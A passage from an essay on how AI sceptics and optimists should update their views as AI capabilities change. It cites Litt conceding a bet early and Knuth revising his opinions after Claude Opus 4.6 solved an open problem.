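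Sceptics can reply that a test is usually a stand-in for something harder to measure, and that sometimes we learn how poor a stand-in it was only after an AI passes it, as Litt did with *Annals* papers. Also, the sceptics who laughed at the multiplication errors aren't necessarily the ones who now ask about concept formation, so the group can seem to retreat even if each member has held the same position throughout.

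Still, we can hold individuals to what they previously counted as evidence. A sceptic who now says that olympiad medals were never relevant must also give up every argument that relied on models failing olympiad problems. A sceptic who did treat those failures as evidence should now shift at least slightly in the other direction. Litt paid up more than three years early. The computer scientist Donald Knuth reacted similarly in March 2026, when Claude Opus 4.6 solved an open problem that he had been working on for several weeks. In a passage that Willison quotes, Knuth wrote that he would "have to revise my opinions" about generative AI one of these days.

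Optimists who would have taken a workforce full of AI agents in 2025 as a sign that superintelligence was close should likewise have become a little less confident when the year ended without such a workforce.
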